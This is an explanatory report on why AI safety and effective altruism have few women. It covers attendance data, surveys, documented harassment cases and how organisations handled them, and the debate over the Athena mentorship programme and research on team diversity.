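Attendance records from EA London suggest that women there became less involved. *Are men more likely to attend EA London events?* covers everyone who came to an event between June 2016 and March 2018. The organisers used software to classify attendees' gender and corrected some entries by hand.

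| Events attended | Men | Women | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 681 | 601 | 1.1 |
| At least 2 | 208 | 120 | 1.7 |
| At least 4 | 94 | 37 | 2.5 |
| At least 10 | 27 | 8 | 3.4 |

EA London began with nearly equal numbers of men and women, but lost women until its regular attendees were about as male as the EA Survey's respondents. About 31% of men came back after their first event, compared with 20% of women. The sample is large enough that this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

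So in London, at least, finding women wasn't the problem. The records don't support the idea that the drop occurred because newcomers felt outnumbered. Women who never returned had been to events where, on average, 49% of those present were women, compared with 45% at the first events of women who did return.

The type of event mattered more. In 2017, women made up 33% of attendance at socials and 45% at talks, reading groups and other events. The monthly social was in a pub, and an organiser from Cambridge knew of at least two committed women there who disliked pub socials. But London's picnics, hikes and film nights had a similar gender ratio, so avoiding pubs probably wouldn't have helped much.

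Nobody recorded what attendees had studied. Perhaps the women more often came from fields that EA had little use for and stopped attending for that reason. Attending an evening talk in London is also only loosely connected to getting a research job, and most of the men who came once did not return either.

### Asking the people who stayed

In summer 2018 the woman who had published the attendance figures ran two focus groups, which she describes in *Why do EA events attract more men than women?*. One had four men, and the other had three women, including her. She picked the most frequent attendees of each gender, excluding paid staff, and asked both groups the same questions about what they gained from events and what put them off.

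Men and women gave similar answers. All of them had become interested in EA because of its ideas, and both groups sometimes felt ill-informed or not clever enough. Lack of time was the most common reason for not attending events, and the women stressed it more, saying that going to an EA event often meant missing something else they would enjoy. The women disliked hearing anti-feminist views and recalled some sexual harassment, but said that problems specific to women weren't a major factor in whether they attended.

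That last answer is hard to generalise. These were some of the few women who had kept coming, so they had either met fewer problems than other women or minded them less. Anyone who had left after one unpleasant evening would not have been in the focus groups. The author recognised this and recommended interviewing women who had come at least three times and then stopped. Until someone does, the focus groups mainly show that a woman could attend EA London regularly without feeling disadvantaged by her gender.

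Bakker and Bos, in *Bridging EA's Gender Gap*, collected views from a larger and less committed group. About 60 people, some 40 of them women, came to their session at an EA conference in Rotterdam in November 2022. Groups of five spent 15 minutes discussing why EA had so few women and 15 discussing what to do about it, using prompts from the organisers. Some participants had known about EA for only a few weeks. Bakker and Bos worked from hasty handwritten notes and didn't count how many people held each view, so the results are best read as hypotheses.

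Participants thought that EA recruited too heavily from science and engineering, and that local groups suffered from a founder effect, in which a mostly male group attracts mostly men and becomes more male over time. They also mentioned the shortage of women speakers, men dominating discussions, flirting in professional settings, and doubts about what use EA had for social scientists.

Men's share of EA fell from 76% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, whereas a strong founder effect should have increased it. Recruiting from science and engineering is a plausible cause of the imbalance in university groups, and a more plausible one in technical safety, where the work requires those skills. It explains less in London, where as many women as men were attending for the first time. Men dominating discussions could explain London's pattern of women attending once and not returning, but the attendance records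 can't confirm this.

In a 2023 essay, a woman who works in academia defended EA's culture, arguing that several of its norms are good for women. She had applied to an EA organisation that reviewed her application anonymously, asked for no photograph and held no face-to-face interview. She felt little pressure to spend money on her appearance. People in EA often introduce strangers who could help each other, which she thought made careers depend less on male friendship groups. She also pointed to mentoring for women, published salary ranges and paid parental leave of four to six months at some organisations.

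She didn't argue that EA is good for women on balance, and had written elsewhere that sexism might one day drive her out. She mainly compared EA with academia, and had never worked for an EA organisation. She also had no experience of the EA and rationalist communities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and said her remarks didn't apply there. Much of the alignment field works in that area, so good norms elsewhere in EA may do little for women in alignment.

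Ratings from EA Global, the movement's main conference series, fall between these accounts. In 2023, men rated how welcome they felt at 4.56 out of 5, while women and non-binary people rated it at 4.46, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Like the focus groups, these ratings leave out anyone who had decided not to come.

### Worry about AI among the public

In the Shorenstein Center's survey of Americans, women trusted AI less than men did and were more likely to associate it with concern, worry and anxiety, while men were more likely to associate it with curiosity, optimism and excitement. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the imbalance exists because women are less interested in the dangers of AI. It also suggests that worry alone isn't enough to bring people into AI safety, since women would otherwise make up at least half of the field.

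However, people can worry about AI without worrying that it will cause a catastrophe. In the 2024 General Social Survey of the US public, 68% of respondents were somewhat or extremely worried that AI would take over many jobs. Among ACX readers, 43% were that worried about existential risk from AI. These figures measure different worries, so they don't show that ACX readers, one of the audiences most exposed to arguments about AI catastrophe, are calmer about AI than the general public. The greater worry among women in the Shorenstein survey could likewise be about jobs, privacy or fake images, none of which leads naturally to alignment research.

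Curiosity about the technology may better predict who enters the technical side of the field. Browsing data in the same Shorenstein report show no significant difference in whether men and women had ever used AI on a desktop computer, but male users spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools and female users 2.9%. Someone who enjoys working with AI models is more likely to learn the skills that alignment jobs require, whatever they think of the risks.

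Such differences in interest may partly reflect opportunity. Employed women were less likely than employed men to report AI training, mentoring or encouragement to use AI at work. Both men and women who had this support used AI more and felt more confident with it. The survey can't show that the support came first, since people who already like AI may seek out training. If it did come first, some women who worry about AI but don't work on it might have become interested in doing so with more support.

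## Reported harassment and how organisations handled it

Sexual harassment could lower women's share of AI safety research by driving some women out of the field or deterring others from joining it. Several women have described harassment in and around the field in detail. In one case, an outside investigator upheld a woman's complaint and found that her employer, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harassment. CEA runs the effective altruism movement's main conferences and online forum but does no safety research. Most of the other evidence is allegations that no independent party has tested publicly.

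### TIME's 2023 investigation

Seven women connected to effective altruism (EA) told TIME that they had experienced harassment, coercion or sexual assault within the community (Alter 2023, *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better*). TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Many of the women spoke anonymously because a small number of people and organisations in EA controlled the best jobs and opportunities.

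Some allegations were about men who could help or harm a woman's career. One woman said that an influential man, whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs, arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She discovered that she was expected to stay at his home instead of a hotel, and said he made a sexual remark when she arrived. Another woman was an undergraduate when she met a man who had held significant roles at two EA-aligned organisations and was speaking at a conference. He invited her to dinner and soon suggested that she join his polyamorous relationship.

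A third woman said that men at informal EA gatherings had tried three times in one year to persuade her to join polyamorous relationships, and had shamed or pressured her when she wasn't interested. In November 2022, she wrote online that EA's culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most access to funding. Many readers supported her, but one called her post bigoted against polyamorous people, and another said the post would make it harder for the community to think clearly.

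Shared housing was also part of the problem. About a third of the residents of one large shared house in the San Francisco Bay Area were effective altruists, and the house regularly hosted effective altruism events. When a woman accused one of the house's leaders, her former boyfriend, of sexual misconduct, the other residents started a shared document to discuss what to do, and one suggested bringing in an informal mediator. Such a house has no human resources department. Someone who complains about a housemate may have to keep living with him, and may also meet him at work events or need his friends' help to find a job.

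The article was about EA as a whole, which also includes people who work on global poverty and animal welfare. Its seven accounts can't be used to estimate how common harassment is, even within EA, because a journalist looking for women with such experiences will find them in any large community. Nobody knows how many women were in EA during those years, or how many others had similar experiences and kept quiet.

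### An AI researcher's account

The closest link to AI safety comes from one of TIME's sources, who later published her own account, *Why I Spoke to TIME Magazine and My Experience as a Female*, under the pseudonym Lucretia. She describes herself as an AI researcher and says her alignment career suffered because of abuse and the response when she reported it. She thinks her experience was more that of a "woman in AI" than a "woman in EA", but says that EA was the most powerful subculture in her part of AI.

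As an undergraduate, Lucretia met a man she describes as an AI safety researcher. She alleges that he abused her, that he harassed women at machine learning conferences, and that he used EA conferences and their afterparties to recruit other men to an ideology that taught them to ignore women's refusals. She later moved to the Bay Area with less than $500 and stayed at his house because he was one of the few people she knew there. She was trying to enter the field and was afraid that if she told anyone, he would discredit her with the influential AI researchers he had connections to.

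Lucretia eventually reported him to the members of a large shared house that he helped to run, hoping they would handle the matter discreetly, as a company or university might. By her account, he told influential AI researchers that she was vindictive and unstable, and a self-described "EA coach" he paid to investigate declared him innocent. A few alignment researchers wrote a document speculating that she was mentally ill or exaggerating. The woman who led the house with him took Lucretia's side and lost tens of thousands of dollars after other members encouraged residents to move out or withhold rent. She also had to stop raising money for her company.

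Lucretia doesn't name the man or the house, so readers can't check her account against other evidence. The coach's conclusion deserves little weight because the accused man was paying for it. Both problems arose because nobody had the authority and independence to investigate.

Lucretia's account is the most direct evidence that harassment has led women to leave the field. She left EA and AI safety "completely for a long time", and says some other women left because of similar experiences, but doesn't say how many. She eventually returned to AI research and found a welcoming community in another city. She says most of the victims she knows of have left the Bay Area for good. She says she isn't sure her experiences are representative of EA or AI safety.

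She argues that the shortage of women made the abuse harder to stop. She had spent most of her life around men and did not recognise what was happening as abuse. She thinks people would have recognised it quickly if there had been more women in that part of the field. If she is right, the gender imbalance partly causes harassment and may also result from it.

### How EA responded to TIME

CEA's community health team, which takes complaints about people in EA and can bar them from CEA's events, replied to the article case by case. One account resembled a public accusation against a man whom CEA had banned almost five years earlier. The team had known for about a year of concerns about the accused leader of the Bay Area house, and had decided not to admit him to future events. It didn't know of two other situations, both involving women who were in college at the time. It said more information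 would follow about the job interview.

This reply partly supports the article, because the team had acted on some of the concerns before TIME published them. It also indicates how little a ban can do, since CEA could keep a man out of its own conferences but had no control over a private house, and hadn't known that this one was hosting EA events.

Some effective altruists thought the article was unfair, arguing that harassment happens in every large movement and that there was basically no evidence that EA was much worse than average. One advised local organisers to tell worried outsiders that the article was sensational and contained no trustworthy information. Others found these replies dismissive. An organiser in Denmark, who was about to run a workshop for talented high-school students, said that anyone who answered his concerns that way would immediately lose his trust.

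The critics were right that the article couldn't establish whether harassment was more common in EA than elsewhere. But much of the article's criticism was about how people in EA responded, and a community can handle complaints badly even if its rate of harassment is average.

There are also reasons to expect a higher risk. One EA member in the discussion listed the community's youth, its surplus of men, drug use, group housing and the mixing of personal and professional life. They also pointed out that many people in EA receive money directly to run their own projects instead of working for a larger organisation. Many alignment researchers also live on grants. A researcher with a personal grant may have no employer to complain to, and their harasser may know the people who decide on the next grant.

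### The complaint at CEA

In November 2024, a man who worked at CEA wrote a long document that included sexual and other highly personal material about a woman on the events team. She made the case public in February 2026. By her account, he sent the document to HR, the chief executive, his manager and two other colleagues. The chief operating officer and the in-house lawyers also received it. By the end of the case, at least 11 people had access to it, in an organisation of about 50.

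Nobody officially told her that the document existed. She found out from a recipient who was afraid of getting into trouble for telling her. She contacted the community health team, which tried to help, but as she understood it, CEA told the team to stay out of an HR matter. For about nine months, the leaders who had the document did nothing to protect her.

She made a formal complaint in August 2025. CEA hired outside lawyers to decide whether the document was harassment, but its own legal team carried out the interviews. She asked to see the document before the lawyers decided, and CEA did not let her. In October, CEA told her that the lawyers had concluded it was harassment.

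She wanted CEA to bar the man temporarily from staff retreats and from EA Global, the conference series it employed her to organise. CEA instead told the two to have no contact, but invited both to the same events and let both use the same office. Staff suggested separate walking routes and mealtimes. CEA also promised to train managers and change its policies, but she resigned.

She then appealed to CEA's board, which appointed a second outside investigator. He found that the colleague's conduct was sexual harassment under the UK's Equality Act 2010, and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it when the colleague wrote and circulated the document. The Worker Protection Act 2023 requires UK employers to take such steps. These findings come from a workplace investigation, and no employment tribunal ruled on the case.

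After the appeal, the chief executive sent her a written apology that used the words "sexual harassment". By then, CEA had begun a process that led to the colleague's resignation, hired an experienced HR manager and introduced a new policy on professional and personal interactions. In a settlement, the woman gave up her right to bring legal claims in return for compensation. CEA paid for her lawyer and agreed to leave out a confidentiality clause, which she had refused to accept and which might have kept the case from ever becoming public.

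#### What the chief executive said

The chief executive also apologised publicly and said that CEA had made serious mistakes. He explained that the colleague had written the document mainly to complain about another employee's behaviour. Employers have to keep such complaints confidential and must not retaliate against the person who makes them. He wrote that staff had focused on evaluating the complaints and had failed to identify and investigate the inappropriate material that came with them. He accepted that CEA should have investigated without waiting for her to ask.

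She found this hard to believe. The man had sent the document to people outside HR, so CEA was no longer dealing with an ordinary confidential complaint. HR could have looked into his complaints while telling him to remove the personal material and stop sharing it. She also pointed out that she was able to ask for an investigation only because one of the recipients had told her about the document, against the leadership's wishes.

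The two investigations had considerably different outcomes, and it isn't clear why. The only differences she knew of were that she had said she would write about the case publicly and that a more senior man had contacted the chief executive on her behalf. The second report could also have persuaded CEA's leaders that the case was more serious than they had thought. The chief executive said legal limits prevented him from disclosing more.

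#### Whether CEA's leaders knew

One commenter objected that her account led readers to believe CEA's leaders had "knowingly" enabled sexual harassment. The commenter thought the colleague had been clumsy, not predatory, and gave CEA credit for the apology and the settlement. She replied that she didn't believe the leaders had acted knowingly. She said the investigator had found no evidence that managers thought harassment was taking place and ignored it. In her view, they failed to recognise the harassment and so enabled it through negligence and ignorance.

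The two sides therefore agree on what the leaders knew but disagree on how much to blame them for not knowing more. The practical risk to other women is similar either way, because employees have little reason to expect protection from managers who can't recognise harassment in a document they have read.

#### Why the case bears on AI safety

The woman organised events, so her resignation did not change the number of female researchers. But many AI safety researchers attend CEA's conferences, CEA has had a team that runs events about AI, and its community health team receives complaints about people in the field. Women who don't trust CEA to deal with harassment may avoid these events or not report what happens there. Missing the events could harm women more than men, since women in EA are more likely than men to say that a regional conference was important in getting them involved.

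Staff also move between CEA and safety organisations. Frances Lorenz, the woman at the centre of the case, left CEA over it and now manages events at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Sarah Gokhale, who also worked on CEA's events staff, says she left because of how badly CEA handled the case, and now works for the funder Coefficient Giving. Both women have stayed in the wider AI safety community.

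### The 2026 call for incident reports

In October 2026, the two women and Geetha, a doctoral student in biosecurity, began collecting reports of sexual harassment, workplace harassment and discrimination. Lorenz (2026) says in *Discrimination in AI safety* that the project focuses on AI safety but also accepts reports from elsewhere in EA. The organisers had already heard many first-hand accounts of missing or ineffective reporting systems and of organisations that dismissed complaints. Gokhale, who moved to the Bay Area in August 2026, says she witnesses sexual harassment and discrimination in AI safety every week.

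People who respond to the call speak confidentially with one of the organisers for about half an hour. They can describe something that happened to them, something they witnessed, or an incident for which they have other evidence. They must give that organiser their name, so that every report has a verified source, but they can remain anonymous to the other two. They then decide how widely the organisers may share the report, and they can change their minds. The organisers would override that decision only to warn someone whose safety was under imminent threat.

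The organisers plan to use the reports to recommend minimum standards for anti-harassment policies, support for people who report harassment, conflicts of interest in handling complaints, and codes of conduct for events and shared offices. They then want funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, to require their grantees to meet these standards. They also plan an open letter that people in the field can sign.

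Going through funders makes sense because a few of them supply so much of the field's money. A small nonprofit could probably ignore an open letter more easily than a condition attached to its grant. The approach would be less effective at AI companies, which don't depend on these grants, and in private houses. Gokhale's job at Coefficient Giving could help the organisers reach one of the main funders, though it also gives her a professional connection to an organisation they want to influence. The organisers say they are acting in a personal capacity, with no funding and no involvement from their employers.

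The content of the standards will matter more than whether an organisation has a policy. CEA had already revised its anti-harassment policy after mishandling an earlier case. Lorenz has argued that its failure in her own case wasn't a policy problem, because the colleague had sent the document directly to some of the people who were supposed to receive complaints. Requiring a written policy would have changed nothing, but sending complaints to an outside investigator whenever senior managers were involved might have helped. The planned guidance on conflicts of interest could include such a rule.

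The reports will also come from a self-selected sample, so their number won't show how common harassment is. Some people will stay silent because they don't trust the organisers or fear that colleagues will recognise their story. The project can still find out how organisations respond to complaints. If several women describe the same failure at different organisations, funders can check whether their other grantees have the same weakness.

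### Social life and work in the Bay Area

In November 2026, the question of whether women must join certain social events to get ahead in AI came up again. *'Horrifying': Meet the Anthropic Researcher Behind Silicon Valley's 'Consensual Non-Consent' Orgies* (Sibarium, 2026) reported that some Bay Area sex parties attracted a disproportionate number of Anthropic and OpenAI employees, and that some women felt pressure to attend for their careers. It quoted an independent AI researcher who had said he thought more highly of AI safety experts who attended. Reason's *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026) replied that there was no evidence that anyone at the companies had pressed female employees to go. The researcher's remark suggests that attendance can affect professional reputations, but one person's opinion can't establish that women who stay away lose opportunities.

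A similar dispute took place two years earlier. Joseph (2024) wrote in *CNC, LSD, and AGI* that she had written about such parties to draw attention to San Francisco's AI culture and its possible effects on how AI develops, not to expose people's private lives.

Reports about the wider technology industry are hard to apply to AI safety. *Private List Warns Woman of "Over a Hundred" Allegedly Predatory Men* (Landymore, 2026) describes a list that women in Silicon Valley share privately to warn one another about these men. The list is said to include prominent investors. The article also mentions 37 incidents that police have logged since 2022 at one "hacker house", a shared home for technology workers. Some AI safety researchers live and socialise in the same circles, but neither number is specific to them, and the article doesn't break down the police incidents by type.

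### Whether harassment explains the imbalance

There are no published data on the rate of harassment in AI safety, how it compares with the rate in other fields, or how many women have left because of it. As an illustration, if 400 men and 100 women entered technical safety research, matching the four-to-one baseline from new doctorates, and all the men stayed, the ratio would rise from 4 to 4.4 if harassment drove out ten women. About 56 women would have to leave for the ratio to reach the nine to one in AE Studio's survey.

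Women leaving because of harassment is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, unless harassment is extremely common or the women who experience it nearly always leave. It could have had a larger effect when the field was small. If three women left a group of 40 men and 10 women, the ratio of men to women would rise from 4 to 5.7. Lucretia first came into contact with the community in about 2016, when far fewer people worked on AI safety than now.

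A mostly male field can also have a high rate of harassment per woman even if its men behave no worse than men elsewhere. If two in every 100 men each harassed one woman a year, a field with 2.1 men for each woman, the ratio among recent MATS applicants, would have about four incidents a year for every 100 women. A field with nine men for each woman would have 18. In this example, recruiting more women would reduce the average woman's risk but not the total number of incidents.

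Publicity about harassment could also deter women from applying. One reader of Lucretia's post worried that an exaggerated picture of abuse in EA would put women off and make the imbalance worse. Women's share of MATS applicants has still risen considerably since the winter after the TIME article, though it might have risen faster without the harassment or the reports of it.

A survey could replace some of this guesswork, but it would need answers from a large share of the women in the field. Suppose 20% of women in a comparable field had experienced harassment at work, and the true figure in AI safety was 30%. Even if researchers knew the first figure exactly, they would need answers from about 140 women in AI safety to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Of the 1,100 people counted in the field in 2025, 110 would be women if their share was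 10%, and 330 if it was 30%.

The survey would also have to reach women who had left. Training programmes that keep in touch with their alumni could ask them, and employers could ask departing staff. Someone would then have to act on the answers. Gokhale says that in her exit interview she criticised how CEA handled the harassment case, and that nobody passed the criticism on to its leaders.

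## The dispute over whether the imbalance matters

People who agree that AI safety has few women disagree about whether this harms the field and how much to spend on changing it. Much of that disagreement came out after November 2023, when Claire Short, a researcher with a background in neuroscience, launched Athena, a mentorship programme for women in alignment. *Announcing Athena* (Short, 2023) invited applications from women and people of other marginalised genders who had some research or technical industry experience. Participants would spend a week together in Oxford, then work remotely with an established researcher for two months.

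Short wrote that the field's culture could seem unwelcoming, and that women might face bias, isolation, a lack of role models and unwanted romantic approaches from male colleagues. She said outreach and support would bring in qualified women and help them stay. She also argued that diverse teams find more innovative solutions, that women benefit from all-women programmes, and that governments need advice on AI from a wider range of experts.

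### The check of Athena's sources

Short cited four sources for these arguments. The commenter Larks, a regular on the EA Forum who wrote its *2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, looked up all four.

Short had cited a 2014 National Geographic article for the claim that a surge in women's involvement "directly correlates with advancements in understanding". Larks found no such claim in the article. It gave examples of male researchers overlooking women's needs, such as in drug testing and seat belt design, which has little bearing on abstract technical work. A 2008 paper by Cox and Fisher described one group of seven women on a software engineering course, with no control group. Another 2008 paper, by Kahveci, covered 74 participants in a women-in-science programme, and its positive result was mainly that they liked the programme. The only student it described as changing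 subject moved from biology to exercise physiology. The last source was a web page that quoted Oxfam on women in politics and linked to no research.

Larks concluded that the four had "very little scientific merit", but would have accepted a simpler argument for Athena, that offering a women-only programme will help with recruitment because some women prefer them.

Freedman, an AI safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, agreed with Larks about the studies but still strongly supported Athena. She wanted better research but didn't expect it, because useful outcomes are hard to define, studies of people are expensive, and political pressure pushes researchers towards one conclusion.

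Short replied that she regretted emphasising the papers. She had based the programme mainly on recent interviews with women in alignment and EA, which had revealed "specific patterns and issues". Interviews are more relevant evidence, but she didn't say how many women she had interviewed or how she had chosen them, so nobody else could check this evidence as Larks had checked the papers.

Freedman wrote that, for a while, it felt as if every senior researcher she approached for mentorship on a project tried to date her instead, then avoided her when she said no. Most of these men were respectful, and the harm came from how often it happened. She lost potential mentors, with what she called serious consequences for her career, but there was no particular man to report. A women's mentorship programme addresses that problem fairly directly, though one person's account can't establish how common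 the problem is.

### Lost talent

A commenter named Lewis offered Short an argument that doesn't depend on women thinking differently from men, summed up as "we need everyone we can get". If many capable people stay away from AI safety because of their gender, the field loses their work. Several readers who doubted Short's claims about diverse teams supported Athena for this reason. Catherine, writing as a member of CEA's community health team, makes a similar point in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*, which mentions the "lost impact" from women's bad experiences in EA.

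The size of the loss depends on women's share of the people suited to the work, *p*, and their share of the people doing it, *q*. If the number of men stays the same, then

missing women per 100 men = 100 × [*p* / (1 − *p*) − *q* / (1 − *q*)]

Suppose women are 25% of the people suited to AI safety research but 10% of the researchers. The field then has about 11 women for every 100 men, when a proportional share would be about 33. Recruiting the 22 or so missing women would increase the total number of researchers by about a fifth.

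The answer changes a great deal with the two percentages, neither of which anyone knows well.

| Women's share of suitable people | Missing per 100 men, if women are 10% of researchers | Missing per 100 men, if women are 20% of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 22.2 | 8.3 |
| 30% | 31.7 | 17.9 |

The first row uses women's share of new doctorates as the baseline for technical research. If women are really 20% of technical researchers, and the survey that gave 10% missed many of them, their share is almost as high as that baseline.

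The calculation also assumes that the field can employ everyone who joins. MATS already turns away most of its applicants, so its size isn't limited by a shortage of them. Adding the missing women would make the pool of candidates a fifth larger. If the number of jobs is fixed, employers hire the best tenth of current candidates, and ability follows the same bell curve in men and women, the average ability of those hired would rise by only about 0.08 standard deviations. But one in six of those hired, and one in six of the very best candidates, would be women who had been missing. If a handful of researchers produce most of the important results, losing one in six of them could harm the field.

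The women who might have worked on AI safety are presumably doing something else, and some of it is valuable. If a woman works on vaccines instead of alignment, the world is worse off only if her alignment work would have been worth more. People who think AI could kill everyone will usually believe it would have been, while others have less reason to.

### Whether women are missing or just scarce

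The word "suitable" in this argument obscures a disagreement about how many suitable candidates are women. If few women have the training for alignment research and want to do it, then fair recruitment would produce a low share of women, and the field has excluded nobody.

An anonymous commenter on Short's announcement took roughly this view. Another reader had called the evidence that male-dominated workplaces exclude women "strong", and the commenter replied with a review of academic hiring that pointed the other way. The review cited a 2003 audit of computer science hiring in the United States and Canada by Stankovic and Aspray, in which women with new PhDs received 0.55 job offers per application and men received 0.19.

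The same audit found that women had applied for six jobs each and men for 25. Multiplying these numbers by the offer rates per application gives about 3.3 offers per woman and 4.8 per man, so women did much better per application but ended up with fewer offers. Stankovic and Aspray thought that women had been more selective about where they applied. If so, their higher success rate doesn't show that departments favoured them, and an employer who wants more women should work on getting them to apply, which is largely what Athena was for.

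Another commenter, apparently the forum user titotal, said the first had come close to cherry-picking. The review covered six possible kinds of bias, and by titotal's count it found parity in three, an advantage for women in one and for men in two. It also left out sexual harassment. The first commenter replied that the dispute was about hiring, but acknowledged having seen nothing on hiring by companies, where many AI safety researchers work.

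The shortage of trained women can explain a ratio of about four men to one woman in technical work, but not nine to one, if that is the true figure. Recruitment can still help despite the shortage, because a safety organisation that persuades a woman to move from another branch of machine learning gains a researcher, even though the number of women in computing stays the same.

### Mixed teams and scientific papers

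Short's claim that diverse teams do better research has been the subject of much larger studies than the ones she cited. Their results conflict.

Some of the evidence most favourable to mixed-gender teams comes from biology and medicine. *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science* (Campbell, Mehtani and colleagues, 2013) compared papers from working groups at an American ecology centre and found that those by mixed-gender teams received 34% more citations than those by single-gender teams. *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) examined 6.6 million medical papers and found that those by mixed-gender teams were more novel and more highly cited. The advantage grew as teams approached equal numbers of men and women.

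Mixed teams might simply contain better scientists. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for each individual researcher, in effect comparing papers that the same person wrote with different kinds of team, and the advantage remained. But if more ambitious projects attract mixed teams, the citations could be due to the project.

The evidence closest to AI safety comes from *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?*, which covers 14,004 co-authored papers on natural language processing. In its model, citations in a paper's first two years peak when either men or women make up about 10% of the authors, then fall as the team becomes more evenly split.

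This looks less like a defence of the nine-to-one ratio once the model's formula is applied to teams of different sizes, each with one author of the minority gender.

| Authors on the paper | Predicted citations, compared with an otherwise similar single-gender team |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14% lower |
| 3 | 7% lower |
| 4 | about the same |
| 5 | 4% higher |
| 10 | 8% higher |

A team needs at least seven members before one person makes up less than 15% of it. Most co-authored papers in the data have two to four authors, so most teams can't come close to the supposed ideal. The model controls for team size only by separating teams of six or more from smaller ones. If papers with ten authors get more citations than papers with six because more people promote them, the estimated effect of the gender mix may wrongly include some of that difference.

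In a field that is 10% women, the share of women also varies from team to team. Random teams of four from such a field would include no women about 66% of the time. So even if the peak is real, it is weak evidence about the best ratio for a whole field.

Who does what on a team may matter as well. In *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used contribution statements from more than 130,000 PLOS papers, mostly biomedical, to separate authors who led the research from those who supported it, and counted citations over five years. For both groups, citations rose with gender diversity up to a point and then fell. In small teams, greater gender diversity among leaders was associated with fewer citations, while in large teams the association was not significant. The most cited teams had all-female leaders and all-male support staff, which neither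 side in the argument over Athena would have predicted.

The benefits of a mixed-gender team may also go mainly to its men. The paper on language processing cites a 2022 study of nearly three million computer science papers, in which Shen and colleagues found that men who worked with more women tended to have better research performance, while women who worked with more men tended to have worse.

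### Team performance in general

Studies of papers belong to a much larger literature on teams. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports in a meta-analysis, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. They registered their methods in advance, searched in 13 languages and tested for bias towards publishing positive results.

The average correlation between demographic diversity (mostly gender and age) and team performance was 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.026. The correlation for gender alone was also positive, but below the researchers' threshold of 0.1 for a substantial correlation. A correlation of 0.014 means that a team with above-average diversity has about a 50.4% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if diversity had no effect.

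Results vary widely around the average. Wallrich and colleagues estimated that in 80% of settings the true correlation for demographic diversity lies between about −0.18 and 0.21. So diversity may help some teams noticeably and harm others, and it is hard to know in advance which. Teams doing creative tasks may be among those it helps. Wallrich told Persuasion that the relationship is more positive in innovation, research and development. But *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* describes earlier studies and reviews of gender diversity and creativity as showing no consistent effect.

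The review *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* mentions a study in which the link between a team's gender mix and its performance disappeared once researchers controlled for members' individual abilities.

None of this transfers easily to alignment. Nearly half of the results in the meta-analysis come from management teams, most of them running companies. Medicine has an obvious reason to benefit from women researchers, because women's bodies are part of what it studies. Citations are also a poor measure of success in alignment, where researchers publish much of their work on LessWrong and a heavily cited paper may do nothing to make AI safer. The best guess is that adding women to a typical alignment team would make little difference to the quality of its ideas, in either direction. The claim that women would improve a team's ideas is therefore one of the weaker arguments for recruiting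 them.

### Whose needs the research serves

Freedman thought the value of a researcher's background depends on how "fundamental" or "applied" the topic is. She didn't think diversity of background mattered either way in fundamental work, such as interpretability, decision theory and the science of deep learning, where people are trying to understand and control AI systems at all. She thought it could help a lot in applied work on how AI systems deal with groups of people.

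One of her examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters want different things, someone has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. A team of similar people may not notice that there is a decision to make. Another commenter extended the seat belt example, arguing that half the people affected by AI will be women, and that a mostly male field could overlook risks that fall mainly on them when it chooses what to study.

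Larks had made a similar distinction, allowing that women might help work out which "distinctly female values" AI should promote, but not in interpretability. So a supporter and a critic of Short's argument largely agreed on where gender could matter. Both also placed interpretability, the topic with the highest share of men among MATS applicants, where gender matters least.

In an earlier debate about EA, Larks objected to using demographic diversity as a stand-in for diversity of opinion, since you can ask people what they think. The same objection applies here, because a company that wants women's preferences in its training data can recruit women as raters, whoever works on the research team. That deals with known differences quite well, but it helps less with problems nobody has thought to ask about, such as those in the seat belt example.

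Berg and colleagues saw women's differing views on alignment as a reason to recruit them, but their evidence came from only about a dozen women. A commenter on Short's announcement thought the real benefit might come from academic background, because more women train in biology and psychology. Another replied that Athena should then favour applicants from those fields. Short had encouraged people with non-traditional backgrounds to apply, but had not required such a background. If academic background is what matters, a programme could get the same benefit more directly by recruiting psychologists of any gender.

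### Public trust

AI safety researchers advise governments on rules that would affect everyone, and Short argued that if only one type of person gives that advice, the policies will reflect that. Transformer made a more general argument, describing a "small, homogeneous community" as driving much of society's preparation for advanced AI. It objected more to friendships, shared funders and shared beliefs than to the gender imbalance. Ideas that circulate among people who live and work together don't get enough outside criticism, and outsiders come to distrust the results. The field also does much of its work outside universities, so it has to earn much of the public trust that university scientists inherit.

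It's reasonable to think that a mostly male field will find it harder to win the public's trust, especially since American women are more worried about AI than men are. But nobody seems to have tested whether the public knows the gender ratio in AI safety or would trust the field more if it changed. Hiring women from the same social circles in Berkeley and London, with the same funders and opinions, would also leave most of Transformer's complaint unanswered.

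### Fairness, and selecting by gender

Wallrich and colleagues write that their results have no bearing on the moral and legal case for equal opportunities. A woman who can't find a mentor because the available ones keep asking her out has been treated badly, whether or not her research would have been good. Harassment should also be addressed whatever the ratio of men to women.

This argument depends least on uncertain data, but it concerns how people are treated, not percentages. A field could be 20% women and treat everyone fairly, or 50% women and treat them terribly. Someone who accepts the argument has good reason to want fair selection and safe ways to report misconduct, but only an indirect reason to care about the ratio.

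The main objection to programmes like Athena is also about fairness. The anonymous commenter who cited the hiring data called such programmes "demographic favouritism" and thought many people who disliked them kept quiet for fear of being called bigoted. A man with the same skills and the same difficulty finding a mentor couldn't apply to Athena. The strength of this objection depends on what a programme offers. Extra mentoring doesn't lower the standard for a later job, and men can apply to MATS and ARENA. Reserving jobs or grants for women would be harder to defend as fair, because each one would be closed to a man who might have been the better candidate.

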